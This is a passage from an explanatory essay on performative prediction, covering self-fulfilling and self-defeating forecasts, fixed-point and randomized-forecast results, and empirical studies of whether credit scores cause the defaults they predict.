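The choice of loss function is therefore a choice about what the school wants to happen. Kim and Perdomo prove that the school can make this choice after training. A single model of p\*, which they call a performative omnipredictor, can supply decisions nearly as good as those of the best rule in a chosen set, for every loss function in a collection, including ones that conflict. The model can be fairly simple even if people's reactions are very complicated.

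Their method for learning such a model needs data in which people received predictions at random. Records from a single formula may not be enough, because the formula always gives people with the same features the same score. If every student with poor attendance received a low score and a tutor, we cannot tell from the records how such students would do without a tutor.

The student's case also depends on using one number as both a forecast and a trigger for help. The school could instead report that she has a 50% chance without a tutor and a 70% chance with one, and both forecasts would be accurate. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026), a survey of the field, suggests a similar approach for loans, predicting default separately for each interest rate. The woman who could repay at 20% but not at 40% would then have two risk scores, and neither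 would have to cause her default to be accurate.

Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that outcome performativity also assumes that each person's outcome depends only on that person's own prediction. This assumption fails in a school with ten tutors, where giving a tutor to an eleventh student means taking one from another student.

### Learning from people who have already reacted

The theory is much more developed than the evidence. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no real-world dataset that records a distribution map. Collecting one would require deploying many different models and observing how people react to each, which could be very expensive or unethical. Most experiments instead take an ordinary dataset and add an invented rule for how people respond. These experiments can show whether an algorithm works under the assumed response, but they are not evidence that real borrowers respond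 that way.

Reactions also take time, but the basic framework assumes that the data have fully adjusted to the current model before anyone retrains it. Suppose the coin lender replaces its uniform scores with the stable model, but only half of the remaining adjustment takes place each year. The default rate among irregular earners will be 73.3% after one year and 75% after two, on its way to 76.7%. A lender that checks after one year will wrongly conclude that its scores are too high. Newer versions of the framework account for this delay by letting the next distribution depend on the present one as well as on the model. Others model several institutions at once, which matters for credit because a borrower may default on one loan after a different lender raises its rate.

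An institution usually trains a model on a sample of people and then applies it to others. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, study what happens if both groups react to the predictions. One of their examples is a navigation app that tests its route predictions on drivers in San Francisco before releasing them to the whole Bay Area. In the worst case, the test drivers behave as the app predicts and everyone else does the opposite, so the app predicts very well in the test and badly after its release.

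They prove limits on how much worse a model can do outside its sample, and the limits become looser as more of the sample reacts. They illustrate this with records of 60,147 people in Germany who lost their jobs in 2012. Fourteen days later, at least one recorded feature had changed for 1,816 of them, or 3%. For a model retrained on the changed records, the limit guarantees with 95% confidence that its error in the wider population will be at most about 0.3 higher than its error on those records. This is a wide margin, since giving everybody a 50% chance scores 0.69 on the logarithmic error used here. Ordinary sampling accounts for only 0.01 of the margin, and the reactions of that 3% account for the rest.

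This is a worst-case limit, and the true difference may be much smaller. Rodemann and colleagues present it as an illustration, since applying it would require records of past predictions, which are usually unavailable. But it reflects a real conflict for a job center that uses predictions to decide who gets training. The more clients the center helps, the less it can learn from their records about people it has not yet reached. Rodemann and colleagues advise applying the original model, trained before anyone reacted, to new people, and using the later records to estimate how many of them will react.

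### The label inside the distribution map

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) reviews 84 works on performative prediction and classifies the ways a model can affect its later data. It separates an "outcome" loop, in which a higher interest rate makes default more likely, from a "model" loop, in which the data come to include only the loans the model approved. These correspond to causal dependence and recording dependence, respectively. The distribution map D(θ) does not separate them, because it gives only the distribution of the features and labels the institution ends up with.

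This makes the framework very general, but it hides differences that matter for institutional facts. In the coin example, 70% of irregular earners default if everyone has the same score, and 76.7% do under the stable model. One possible reason is that higher interest rates cause 67 more people in every 1,000 to miss payments. Another is that everyone pays as before, but loan officers who see the high scores consider 67 more people unlikely to pay, which is enough to put them in default under European rules. Both cases have the same distribution map, μ, ε, stable model, optimal model and number of retraining rounds.

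The framework does not cover changes in definition. Its basic version assumes that using the same model again always produces the same data, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner say that it deliberately covers only changes that result from the model. If a regulator moves the threshold for default from 90 days to 180, the labels will be different the next day even though the model is the same. An analyst could start again with a new distribution map, but the mathematics would provide no way to judge which definition was better.

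Kehrenberg and colleagues ask where labels come from after a model goes into use. They worry that an institution may have to wait years to learn whether applicants who changed their finances had really become safer borrowers. That is a real difficulty, but they treat the "true label" as something the institution can learn by waiting, when somebody also has to decide what counts as default.

*Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) criticizes the whole literature for treating performativity as a technical problem, and recommends "continuous institutional engagement" instead of a search for equilibrium. The criticism is fair where the dispute is about who defines default or what a school should aim for. It is less persuasive as a reason to give up the mathematics, since an institution that keeps retraining its model needs to know whether it is approaching something like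 Miller's worst case. The mathematical and institutional work also depend on each other. If the 67 additional defaults come from interest rates, the lender can prevent them only by changing what it charges. If they come from the loan officers' opinions, it can prevent them by hiding the score from the officers, without changing what any borrower pays.

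## Whether a published prediction can always come true

A lender that keeps retraining its model may reach a stable one, whose scores match the defaults they help to cause. Long before anyone studied these models, economists disagreed about whether such a match must exist. The Austrian economist Oskar Morgenstern thought that public forecasts generally defeat themselves. According to *Morgenstern Dismissed Harvard's ABC Curves Saying Economic Forecasting Is Inherently Impossible* (2019), he wrote his 1928 book on forecasting while at Harvard, and in it he rejected the Harvard Economic Service's attempts to find regular patterns in the economy.

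*Von Neumann, Morgenstern, and the Creation of Game Theory* (Leonard 2010) describes several of Morgenstern's objections to economic forecasting. Some apply to any economic forecast, such as his complaint that samples were too small and too mixed for statistical inference. Another applies only to forecasts that people hear about, because consumers form expectations from the forecast and their reactions make it false. Like Merton twenty years later, Morgenstern contrasted the social sciences with astronomy in this respect.

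Ludwig von Mises argues in *The Ultimate Foundation of Economic Science* that if people hear in May that a boom will last until December, they will try to sell before December, and the boom will end early. The forecaster could allow for this by announcing an earlier date, but then people would sell earlier still. Morgenstern compared the difficulty to Sherlock Holmes's flight from Professor Moriarty. If Holmes takes the train to Dover, Moriarty will be waiting there, so Holmes should get off at a station on the way. But Moriarty can work that out too, so perhaps Holmes should go to Dover after all, and the reasoning never ends.

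### Forecasts that allow for their own effect

Two papers answered this argument in 1954. Herbert Simon, who had learned of the problem from Friedrich Hayek's work, wrote about election polls, which can draw voters toward the leader or toward the underdog. Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* covered social predictions more generally. Both papers used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to show that under certain conditions at least one forecast equals the outcome it produces.

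Suppose a regulator publishes the share p of a group of troubled firms that it expects to default next year, and the government helps the group in proportion to the forecast. The share that defaults is 0.8 − 0.5p. If the regulator announces 80%, the help reduces the default rate to 40%. If it corrects its forecast to 40%, the firms get less help and 60% of them default. If it corrects the forecast to 60%, the default rate is 50%. Each correction is wrong again, as Morgenstern expected. But the regulator can solve p = 0.8 − 0.5p, which gives p ≈ 0.53. If it announces 53%, about 53% of the firms will default.

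The same reasoning works for any continuous reaction, meaning one in which the outcome never jumps as the forecast gradually changes. The outcome minus the forecast can't be negative when the forecast is 0%, because a default rate can't be below 0%, and it can't be positive when the forecast is 100%, because a default rate can't be above 100%. Because this difference changes continuously in between, it must be zero for some forecast, and that forecast is correct.

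The proof holds even if repeated corrections never approach the correct forecast. The philosopher Roger Buck assumed in 1963 that they had to, and Grunberg and Modigliani (1965) replied in *Reflexive Prediction* that he had misunderstood the theorem. If announcing a default rate of p made the actual rate 1 − p, a regulator that first announced 40% would see 60%, then announce 60% and see 40%, and alternate forever. A forecast of 50% would still have been correct.

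A forecaster can know that a correct forecast exists without knowing what it is. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster must know how people will react, including how far they will believe the forecast. If the government reacts only half as strongly as the regulator thinks, the default rate is 0.8 − 0.25p and the correct forecast is 64%. A regulator that announced 53% would see 67% of the firms default. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a general model of markets under uncertainty, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster uses a very narrow class of data, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved.

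Grunberg and Modigliani assumed that the forecaster could make correct predictions in private, and argued that anyone who could do so must also know how people react to information. That doesn't seem to follow, because a lender can predict defaults well under one pricing rule without knowing what its borrowers would do under another.

### How a cutoff breaks the proof

The proof can fail when an institution reacts with a cutoff, like the school that tutored either everyone or no one. Suppose the government rescues the firms only if the forecast is at least 50%, and that 30% default with a rescue and 80% without one. If the regulator announces a number below 50%, 80% of the firms default, and if it announces 50% or more, 30% do, so no single number is correct. The outcome minus the forecast jumps from about +30 points just below the cutoff to −20 points at the cutoff, without passing through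 zero.

Only a downward jump in the outcome can rule out every accurate forecast. As the forecast rises from its lowest value to its highest, the outcome minus the forecast starts at zero or above and ends at zero or below, and it can skip zero on the way down only by jumping downward. A cutoff that brings help to people at high risk can cause such a jump, leaving a forecaster with no accurate number to announce. If higher forecasts only ever make the outcome jump upward, at least one accurate forecast always exists.

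*Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity* (Harel, 2026) collects other reasons why reactions may not be continuous. An election with ten voters has only eleven possible vote shares, so a forecast of 25% can't be exactly right. Newspapers round the polls they publish. Shoppers may react quite differently to prices of $39.99 and $40. Henshel, an earlier critic, suggested that the theorem might not apply to any real cases.

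These objections are logically sound but vary in importance. In an electorate of a million, one vote is 0.0001 percentage points, and nobody would call a forecast wrong for missing by that much. The rescue cutoff is a serious problem, because the best single forecast, 50%, still misses by 20 points.

### Choosing the forecast at random

Juan Carlos Perdomo, who was lead author on the 2020 paper on performative prediction, returned to Morgenstern's question in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*. His solution lets the forecaster choose between numbers at random. In the rescue example, the regulator could announce 49.9% with a probability of 0.4 and 50% with a probability of 0.6 each year. Its forecasts would average almost exactly 50%, and the default rate would average 50% too, because 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 30% = 50%.

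Perdomo proves that a forecaster can always find such a rule efficiently, without knowing in advance how people react and without assuming that their reactions are continuous. He does assume that forecasts affect only the outcome and not the features. The procedure uses algorithms designed to forecast against an opponent who sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. One of them, called K29, works as follows:

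1. For each number it could announce, the algorithm adds up its past errors (outcome minus forecast), giving more weight to cases and forecasts similar to the present one. A positive total means that similar forecasts have tended to be too low.
2. If the total for a forecast of 1 is zero or positive, the algorithm announces 1. Otherwise, if the total for a forecast of 0 is zero or negative, it announces 0.
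3. In all other cases, it announces a number for which the total is zero.

Such a number exists because the weights change continuously with the forecast, so the total can't jump past zero. This is essentially Grunberg and Modigliani's argument, except that the continuity is in the forecaster's own calculations, where the forecaster can guarantee it, rather than in other people's behavior.

After many rounds, the forecaster keeps all the rules it has used and picks one at random for each new case. The forecasts then match the outcomes on average, both overall and on a list of further checks, such as one for each group of borrowers, within a margin of error that shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds. Under Perdomo's formula, a lender with a million past loans and 100 checks can be 95% confident that the average error on each check is at most about 0.02. A national forecaster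 like the Harvard Economic Service would have only 600 rounds even if it published every month for 50 years, and the guaranteed margin for a single check would be about 0.32, which is too wide to be much help.

The guarantee also covers only checks that change continuously with the forecast. In the rescue example, an analyst who separated the years with a forecast of 49.9% from those with a forecast of 50% would find a default rate of 80% in the first group and 30% in the second. The forecasts would still pass a check that treats 49.9% and 50% as nearly the same.

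In Perdomo's own example, the forecasts pass every continuous check and are still useless. The chance of the event is p + 0.01 if the forecast p is at most 0.5, and p − 0.01 if p is higher. Every forecast therefore misses by exactly one percentage point. A forecaster who tosses a coin to choose between 0.5 and a number just above it is too low half the time and too high the other half, so the errors cancel out.

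| Forecast | Chance of the event | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 21% | 0.17 |
| 0.5 or just above it, at random | 50% on average | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 79% | 0.17 |
| 1 | 99% | 0.01 |

The random forecasts are always about 50%, so they explain none of the variation in what happens. They also have nearly the highest squared error of any forecast in the example. Announcing 0 or 1 gives an error of only 0.01, because the event then almost never or almost always happens.

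Perdomo concludes that a good predictor must steer outcomes as well as match them. That is right if the aim is low squared error, but squared error gives no reason to prefer steering in one direction over the other. If the event is default, announcing 0 leads to about 10 defaults per 1,000 borrowers and announcing 1 leads to about 990, and both forecasts have the same error.

### Reactions that defeat a forecast

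Philosophers have discussed the same problem as "reflexive prediction". Buck calls a prediction reflexive if publishing it changes whether it is true, because people believe it and act on it. He also requires that something about the publication or its effects be abnormal or unexpected. In his main example, an economist forecasts a glut of wheat and a fall in its price. Farmers believe the forecast and plant other crops, so the glut never comes.

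In 1973 Romanos proposed a broader definition, under which a prediction is reflexive if the way its author words and publishes it helps make it true or false. In 2011 Kopec suggested a weaker version, in which publication only has to change the probability of the event. This version suits risk scores best, since a borrower with a score of 20% does not prove the score wrong by repaying.

Harel argues that definitions like Romanos's include too much. Suppose a scholar predicts how many papers the open journals in her field will publish, and her number is one too high. If she publishes the prediction in one of those journals, her own paper makes it correct, although nobody has reacted to it. Harel's definition requires people to believe the prediction and act on that belief. It also compares a theory's record before people believed it with its record afterward, to avoid speculating about what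 would have happened without publication. This comparison is easier to check, but a bad harvest could also worsen a wheat economist's record in the later period. Harel therefore requires the reaction to have been enough to make the forecast false, and it is hard to see how anyone could establish this without asking what would have happened otherwise.

Harel distinguishes three kinds of self-defeating reaction. A "weak" reaction, such as the rescue of the firms, is predictable, and the people who react are not trying to prove the forecast wrong. A "strong" reaction is one nobody could have predicted, as when a physicist announces that an asteroid will hit the Earth in 100 days and an engineer invents a way to stop it. In a "vicious" reaction, people try to make the forecast false. In Harel's example, wheat growers cut production to discredit the government economist who sets the price of wheat.

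Grunberg and Modigliani had compared such deliberate opposition to a game of matching coins in which one player must show his coin first. They agreed that it makes correct public prediction impossible, but did not think this mattered in practice. Harel suggests that deliberate opposition may explain some of the shortages that follow price controls. That is plausible, but there are other explanations, and Harel admits that firms would try to hide what they were doing.

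Harel and Perdomo disagree much less than their conclusions suggest, because they ask different questions. Harel asks whether a single announced value can equal the outcome, and concludes that self-defeating reactions make this impossible in some cases. Perdomo proves that forecasts chosen partly at random can always match outcomes on average over many cases. Both are correct about the rescue cutoff, and Perdomo's own example has no accurate single forecast either.

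Both are also right about deliberate opposition. Suppose an opponent makes an event happen whenever the forecast is below 50% and prevents it otherwise. No single forecast would be accurate. But the forecasts of an algorithm like K29 would settle around 50%, and the event would happen about half the time, so the forecasts would be calibrated on average but not useful to anyone.

Harel and Perdomo differ more over inventive reactions. Harel holds that a true forecast is impossible if nobody can specify how people will react. Perdomo's procedure doesn't need this information, because it learns from outcomes, but it does need many similar cases. It would be useless for the asteroid, which can hit only once. A lender has many loans to learn from. If applicants find a new way around its rules, its scores will be wrong for a while, but it can keep correcting them as more loans come due.

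### An applicant with two accurate scores

A forecaster can also face the opposite problem of having more than one accurate forecast to choose from. Suppose a lender gives an applicant a cheap loan if her predicted chance of default is below 20%, and a costly loan otherwise. She has a 10% chance of default with the cheap loan and a 30% chance with the costly one. A prediction of 10% would be accurate, and so would a prediction of 30%. Other predictions would be wrong. For example, a prediction of 15% would get her the cheap loan, and her chance of default would then be 10%.

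Calibration gives the lender no reason to prefer either score, because either would be accurate. If 1,000 applicants like her all have scores of 10%, about 100 will default, and if they all have scores of 30%, about 300 will.

The lower score does have the smaller squared error, 0.09 compared with 0.21, but only because, as in the coin example, squared error is smaller when outcomes are more predictable. If the cutoff were 50%, and her chance of default were 30% with the cheap loan and 90% with the costly one, the higher score would have the smaller squared error.

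In the original example, the lender's final score depends on the score its first model gives. If the first model gives these applicants 22%, they get the costly loan, 30% of them default, and the retrained model gives them 30%. If the first model gives them 18%, they get the cheap loan and the score settles at 10%. A four-point difference in the first score, which might be due to chance in old data, leads to 200 more defaults for every 1,000 borrowers.

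The lender could even use both scores at once. Suppose it randomly assigns a score of 10% to half of 1,000 identical applicants and 30% to the other half. About 50 people in the first half default and 150 in the second. The scores are perfectly calibrated and have an AUC of 0.66, even though the applicants were identical until the lender scored them.

Either of two forecasts about Merton's bank, survival or failure, could also have been accurate. Palacio-Vera uses bank runs as an example of how a group of "trackers" behaves, meaning people who do what they expect others to do. If they fully believe a public forecast, it can come true even if the forecaster could not have made a correct prediction in private. The forecaster's main difficulty is getting people to believe it. A lender doesn't need the applicant to believe her score, because she has to pay the interest rate the lender attaches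 to it even if she doubts the score or never sees it.

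## How much credit scores cause the defaults they predict

In 2014 the legal scholars Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale argued that credit scores can cause financial distress as well as predict it. Several economists have tried to measure how often this happens. Their answers differ widely, partly because a small change in a score matters much more to some borrowers than to others.

### From a low score to a missed payment

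American credit scores usually run from 300 to 850, and a higher score means a lower risk of default. The scores are designed to predict whether a person will be at least 90 days late on any debt within the next two years. Albanesi and Vamossy (2024) report in *Credit Scores* that the size and interest rate of a loan depend mostly on the applicant's score, even when a house or car secures the loan.

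A low score can cause default by raising the interest rate, as with the woman who could repay at 20% but not at 40%. Even borrowers with fairly good scores can pay more. In an example from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, a car buyer with a score of 730 could pay an interest rate 3.6% higher than someone with a score above 800.

Refusals and lower credit limits can also lead to default. A worker who can't borrow $800 to repair her car may lose her job and then miss her card payments. A customer who owes $2,000 on a card with a $5,000 limit is using 40% of the limit. If her score falls and the bank cuts the limit to $2,500, she is using 80%. Scoring models take this percentage into account, so her score may fall again before she has missed a payment.

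But a refusal can also prevent a default, if the new loan would have been more than the borrower could manage.

People with low scores default more often, but this does not show which effect is larger, or even that scores have any effect. Someone who loses her job may miss some small payments, which lowers her score, and then default on a large loan because she still has no income. Her low score would have predicted the default without causing it. Defaults also lower scores. According to *Life after (Soft) Default* (2023), scores fall by about 100 points after a 90-day delinquency, partly because the scoring formula counts the delinquency. Five years later they are still about 40 points lower than those of people with similar histories who did not default.

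To separate cause from prediction, researchers need scores that change for a reason unrelated to the borrower's finances.

### A five-point test

Duarte and Fonseca (2026), in *Self-Fulfilling Credit Scores*, found such a reason in a rule about credit inquiries. When a person applies for a loan, the lender checks her credit report, which records an inquiry. Scoring formulas treat inquiries as a sign of risk. To avoid penalizing people for comparing lenders, the rule counts several inquiries within 14 days as one.

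Suppose one person applies to two lenders 13 days apart, and another applies to two lenders 15 days apart. Both credit reports list two inquiries, but the scoring formula has a 14-day cutoff, so it counts one inquiry for the first person and two for the second. The two-day difference is probably almost useless for predicting who will repay. If people just past the cutoff default more often than people just before it, the likely cause is their lower scores. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design. It assumes that the two groups are otherwise alike, which would be false if, for example, careful borrowers knew the rule and timed their applications to fall within the 14 days.

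A rule about dates determined whether a credit inquiry counted toward a person's score. An additional counted inquiry lowered scores by five points on average. This had no effect on default among people with clean records, but it raised the default rate by 3.2 percentage points over two years among people who already had derogatory marks, such as late payments or debts in collection.

One plausible reason for the difference is that people with clean records usually have scores well above lenders' cutoffs for refusing credit, and savings or other cards to fall back on. People with derogatory marks are more likely to be near a cutoff. *Credit and Voting* (2024) uses cutoffs between 560 and 660 where credit limits suddenly rise. Losing five points could put someone below such a cutoff.

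Duarte and Fonseca estimate that at least 13% of the relationship between scores and default is self-fulfilling for people with derogatory marks. If low scorers in this group defaulted 20 percentage points more often than high scorers, the scores would cause at least 2.6 of those points, and other differences between the borrowers would account for the rest.

The increase of 3.2 percentage points is surprisingly large for a five-point change in the score. Albanesi and Vamossy found that 44% of subprime borrowers and 22% of near-prime borrowers defaulted within two years. On a common version of the scale, subprime means 500 to 600 and near-prime means 601 to 660, so the middles of the two bands are about 80 points apart. At that rate, default rates would differ by about 1.4 percentage points for a five-point difference in score. If the increase of 3.2 percentage points were typical, the effect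 of scores on default would be larger than the whole observed relationship between them.

This comparison is rough, because the two studies used different samples and people with derogatory marks may be unusually sensitive to small changes. Still, it is a reason to trust the cautious figure of 13% more than any figure scaled up from the 3.2 points. Multiplying the 3.2 points by 20 for a 100-point fall would predict a 64-percentage-point increase in default, which is hard to believe.

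The study also covers only the harm a credit history does to a borrower through the score. The extra inquiry changed the score but not the report, so lenders who ignored the score and read the report would have had no reason to treat the two groups differently. The study therefore leaves out any defaults that lenders cause by reacting directly to a bankruptcy or late payment on the report. The people studied had also applied for credit at least twice in a few weeks, and may have needed the money more than most.

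### An online marketplace and a rule in Peru

Amiyatosh Purnanandam and Alexander Wirth found a much larger effect among borrowers on an online lending marketplace, according to the abstract in Public Citizen's *Study finds credit score changes affect default rate*. They used a regulatory change in March 2020 that altered the scores of some borrowers but not others with similar risk. A score one standard deviation higher reduced default over the following year by 76%, which would cut a 10% chance of default to 2.4%.

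In Albanesi and Vamossy's national sample, one standard deviation is 108 points. Near-prime borrowers there default half as often as subprime borrowers, whose scores are about 80 points lower. If default kept falling at that rate, a score 108 points higher would go with a default rate about 61% lower. An effect of 76% is larger than that, so it would again imply that scores contain no information about borrowers, unless marketplace borrowers are very different from the rest of the population. The pandemic also disrupted jobs and lending in the same month, so the estimate is reliable only if the pandemic and the relief programs affected both groups of borrowers equally.

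Garmaise and Natividad (2017), in *Consumer Default, Credit Reporting, and Borrowing Constraints*, studied a rule in Peru. Banks there rate each borrower from 0 (normal) to 4 (loss) according to how late the borrower is. When banks disagree about someone, they must all adopt the worst rating from any bank that holds at least 20% of that person's debt. In the study period, 2001 to 2011, many Peruvians borrowed in both soles and US dollars, so a change in the exchange rate could move a bad loan above or below 20% of a borrower's debt.

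Suppose a woman is far behind on a $300 loan from one bank and up to date on a loan of 3,700 soles from another. When a dollar costs 3.00 soles, the bad loan is worth 900 soles, or 19.6% of her debt. If the dollar rises to 3.10 soles, the bad loan becomes 20.1% of her debt, and the second bank has to downgrade her even though she hasn't missed any more payments. A borrower with the same debts but the currencies reversed would keep her good rating.

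Garmaise and Natividad compared borrowers whose bad loans were just above and just below 20% after such currency movements. Borrowers above 20% had slightly worse ratings for about five months. Their loan balances did not change in the first year, but were more than 30% lower by the second year and more than 35% by the third. Within three years, they were 2.7 percentage points more likely to have had a loan in judicial collection, which follows severe delinquency, compared with an average of 13%. The 2.7-point difference falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

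Some of these borrowers tried to repair their credit standing. Among those who already had a loan in judicial collection, borrowers above the line were 12 percentage points more likely to pay off such a loan in full within a year, but also 10 percentage points more likely to have a different loan enter judicial collection within three years. Perhaps they used money they needed for one debt to pay another, or could no longer borrow to get through a bad month.

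The banks could have looked up why a borrower was downgraded and ignored the downgrade. Garmaise and Natividad suggest that doing so may not have been worth the effort, or that banks feared other borrowers would mistake leniency for weakness. They also consider a simpler explanation, that poor ratings forced banks to set aside more money against losses. The timing makes this less likely, because lending fell after the ratings had recovered, though the old downgrade remained in the borrower's credit history.

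Garmaise and Natividad also estimate that the bad rating accounts for 25% to 65% of the fall in borrowing after all of a person's banks rate her 4. This estimate concerns how much people borrow rather than whether they default, so it isn't directly comparable to Duarte and Fonseca's 13%. In a similar calculation, the rating accounts for 53% of the one-year rise in judicial collection, but the result was not statistically significant when Garmaise and Natividad compared only borrowers closer to the 20% line.

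### Why the estimates differ

| Borrowers | Change in score or rating | Effect on repayment |
|---|---|---|
| Americans with clean records | One more counted inquiry | No detectable change in default |
| Americans with derogatory marks | One more counted inquiry | Default up 3.2 percentage points in two years |
| Americans on an online marketplace | Score one standard deviation higher | Default down 76% in one year |
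| Peruvians with one bad loan | Average rating worse by less than 0.1 of a class | Judicial collection up 2.7 percentage points within three years |

Part of the difference comes from the units. The 76% is a relative change, while the 3.2 percentage points are an absolute one. If 40% of people with derogatory marks would have defaulted anyway, an increase of 3.2 percentage points is a relative increase of 8%. One standard deviation of a credit score is also likely to be many times larger than five points.

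The borrowers also had different alternatives. A bank customer with two cards and a good record can cope with a refusal. Marketplace borrowers may have come to the platform because banks would not lend them what they needed, and the Peruvians in the study all had at least one loan in serious trouble. Small changes in a rating plausibly do more harm to people with fewer choices, and Duarte and Fonseca's two groups fit that pattern.

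Chance is another likely reason. Both the American inquiry rule and the Peruvian 20% rule changed ratings only slightly on average, yet repayment seemed to respond strongly. A few people's ratings may have changed a lot without much effect on the average. But when the average change is so small, a slight difference between the people on the two sides of a cutoff can produce a misleadingly large estimate. These studies are good evidence that scores cause some defaults, but weaker evidence of how many.

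### Interest rates, easier credit and deleted records

None of the three studies shows how much of the harm comes from high interest rates and how much from refusals. Loan records alone can't separate the effect of a high rate from the riskiness of the borrowers who accept one, because safer borrowers may find a cheaper lender.

In 2009 Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman published a field experiment that did separate them. A South African lender mailed loan offers at randomly chosen interest rates, then lowered the rate for some of those who accepted. These borrowers had accepted the same offer as others who paid more, so only the price differed. Karlan and Zinman found weak evidence that a lower rate by itself improved repayment, and stronger evidence that people repaid more reliably when the lender promised cheap future loans to those who did. *Real Effects of Search Frictions in Consumer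 Credit Markets* also compares similar borrowers who were in effect offered expensive or cheap loans at random, in this case for cars, but it examines whether they took the loans and what they bought.

Higher scores also seem to have caused defaults among some borrowers by giving them access to more credit. In *Winners and Losers of Marketplace Lending*, Chava, Paradkar and Zhang followed people who borrowed through a large online marketplace. Many used the money to pay down their credit cards, and their scores rose by 14 to 21 points, depending on the comparison group. Card companies then raised their limits. Within a year the borrowers' card balances had returned to the old level, and they still had the marketplace loan to repay. Chava and Paradkar report that card defaults then rose sharply, especially among subprime borrowers.

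Other studies are more reassuring. *Marketplace lending and consumer credit outcomes* compares borrowers on Prosper, an American lending website, with applicants who did not get a loan. The borrowers had more debt but significantly lower delinquency. The loans may have helped, or safer applicants may have been more likely to get them. Azevedo, Lafortune and colleagues (2019) avoided this problem by comparing applicants just above and below a Paraguayan bank's cutoff. They found that approval lowered credit scores, but found limited evidence that it increased unpaid debt.

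If bad records cause defaults, deleting those records might prevent some defaults. Garmaise and Natividad cite two earlier studies in which lending increased after negative information disappeared from people's credit files. But more lending does not prove that fewer people default, as the marketplace borrowers' experience shows.

In April 2023 the three national US credit bureaus finished deleting medical debts under $500 from credit reports. *The Effects of Deleting Medical Debt from Consumer Credit Reports* (Duarte, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026) compared people whose debts had been just below and just above $500. The deletions reduced the number of medical debts on people's reports by 61%, but had no detectable effect on their credit scores, credit limits or repayment over the next two years.

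This is probably because lenders had learned very little from the deleted debts. Duarte and colleagues trained one scoring model with medical debts and an otherwise identical one without them, and the two predicted default almost equally well. Medical debt does predict default when used alone, but the rest of a credit report already contains most of the same information. A bankruptcy, by contrast, can strongly affect a lender's decision.

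The medical-debt study can rule out an average increase in scores of more than about 5.5 points, but not an increase of five points, which is the size of the change that mattered for people with derogatory marks in Duarte and Fonseca's research. However, if scores had risen that much and the rise had helped people repay, their repayment records should have shown some improvement, and they showed none.

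### How a score gains from the defaults it causes

Duarte and Fonseca also concluded that a company that produces credit scores would want to prevent self-fulfilling defaults if it aimed for accurate forecasts, but not if it aimed to separate defaulters from everyone else, because the defaults a score causes improve its results on the second aim.

Suppose a company gives low credit scores to 1,000 people and high scores to another 1,000. If lenders ignored the scores, 30% of the low scorers and 10% of the high scorers would default. Charging the low scorers more would raise their default rate to 40%, while offering them smaller, cheaper loans would lower it to 20%. In all three cases, the company knows the resulting default rates and adjusts its forecasts to match them.

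| Lenders' response to low scores | Default rate, low scorers | Default rate, high scorers | AUC | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller, cheaper loans | 20% | 10% | 0.60 | 0.125 |
| None | 30% | 10% | 0.66 | 0.150 |
| Higher interest rates | 40% | 10% | 0.70 | 0.165 |

If lenders ignore the scores, there are 400 defaulters and 1,600 repayers, which makes 640,000 pairs of one defaulter and one repayer. The score ranks the defaulter as riskier in 270,000 pairs and ties in 300,000. Counting ties as half gives an AUC of 420,000 out of 640,000, or 0.66. With higher interest rates, there are 500 defaulters and 1,500 repayers, which makes 750,000 pairs. The score ranks the defaulter as riskier in 360,000 of these and ties in 330,000, so the AUC is 0.70.

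The AUC rises because the two groups' default rates are now further apart. The score has not improved, since it still puts the same people in the same groups. Squared error gets worse because low scorers' outcomes are harder to predict at a default rate of 40% than at 30%. Their average squared error rises from 0.21 to 0.24, while that of the high scorers stays at 0.09, so the average of the two groups rises from 0.150 to 0.165.

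Defaults caused by the score would not always raise AUC. If the additional 100 defaults had been among the high scorers, AUC would have fallen from 0.66 to 0.57. But it is low scores that lead to refusals and high interest rates, and Duarte and Fonseca found an effect only among people with derogatory marks, who tend to have low scores.

Squared error doesn't always discourage harm either. As in the coin example, it falls when a default rate already above 50% rises further. Albanesi and Vamossy found a default rate of 68% among "deep subprime" borrowers, who have the lowest scores. If low scores raised that rate to 78%, the group's average squared error would fall from 0.218 to 0.172.

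A company could also hide the loss of accuracy by reporting how much better its forecasts are than predicting the same chance of default for everyone. When lenders ignore the scores, predicting 20% for everyone has a squared error of 0.160, and the two-group forecast reduces that error by 6%. When lenders charge low scorers more, predicting 25% for everyone has a squared error of 0.188, and the two-group forecast reduces it by 12%. By this measure, the score looks twice as useful in the second case, even though it caused 100 of the defaults.

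Scoring companies have a practical reason to care about separation. Albanesi and Vamossy describe an American credit score as a ranking of consumers, not a probability of default. A score of 620 therefore can't be compared with the actual default rate, but a scoring system's AUC is easy to calculate. Albanesi and Vamossy estimate that a widely used score has an AUC of about 0.85 and that their own machine-learning model reaches 0.91.

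Both figures come from a period when lenders were already using the conventional score. That score may have caused some of the defaults in the test, and the new model may have learned to predict those as well. The new model's advantage is probably real, because it used information from the same credit reports and did better on the same outcomes. But its AUC could change if lenders adopted it, since they would then refuse and overcharge different people.

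### How much of the score is information

Loans whose terms did not depend on credit scores provide some evidence that scores reveal something about borrowers. Until a recent change in the law, American graduate students could borrow up to the full cost of their studies from the federal government if they had no recent serious derogatory marks on their credit reports. The government did not use credit scores to set the amount or the interest rate. Matsudaira, Monarrez and Ritter (2026), in *Graduate Student Loan Performance and Implications for the New Federal Lending Limits*, studied students who began repaying between 2011 and 2016. Of the factors they examined, a student's credit score before enrolling was the strongest predictor of default within three years, followed by the type of degree and then typical earnings of the program's past graduates.

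A student's credit score did not affect the price of her federal loan, so it could not have caused her default by making that loan more expensive. It could still have raised the cost of her car or credit card and left her with less money for the student loan. Even so, a score that predicts default on such a loan years later probably reflects something about the student's finances or habits.

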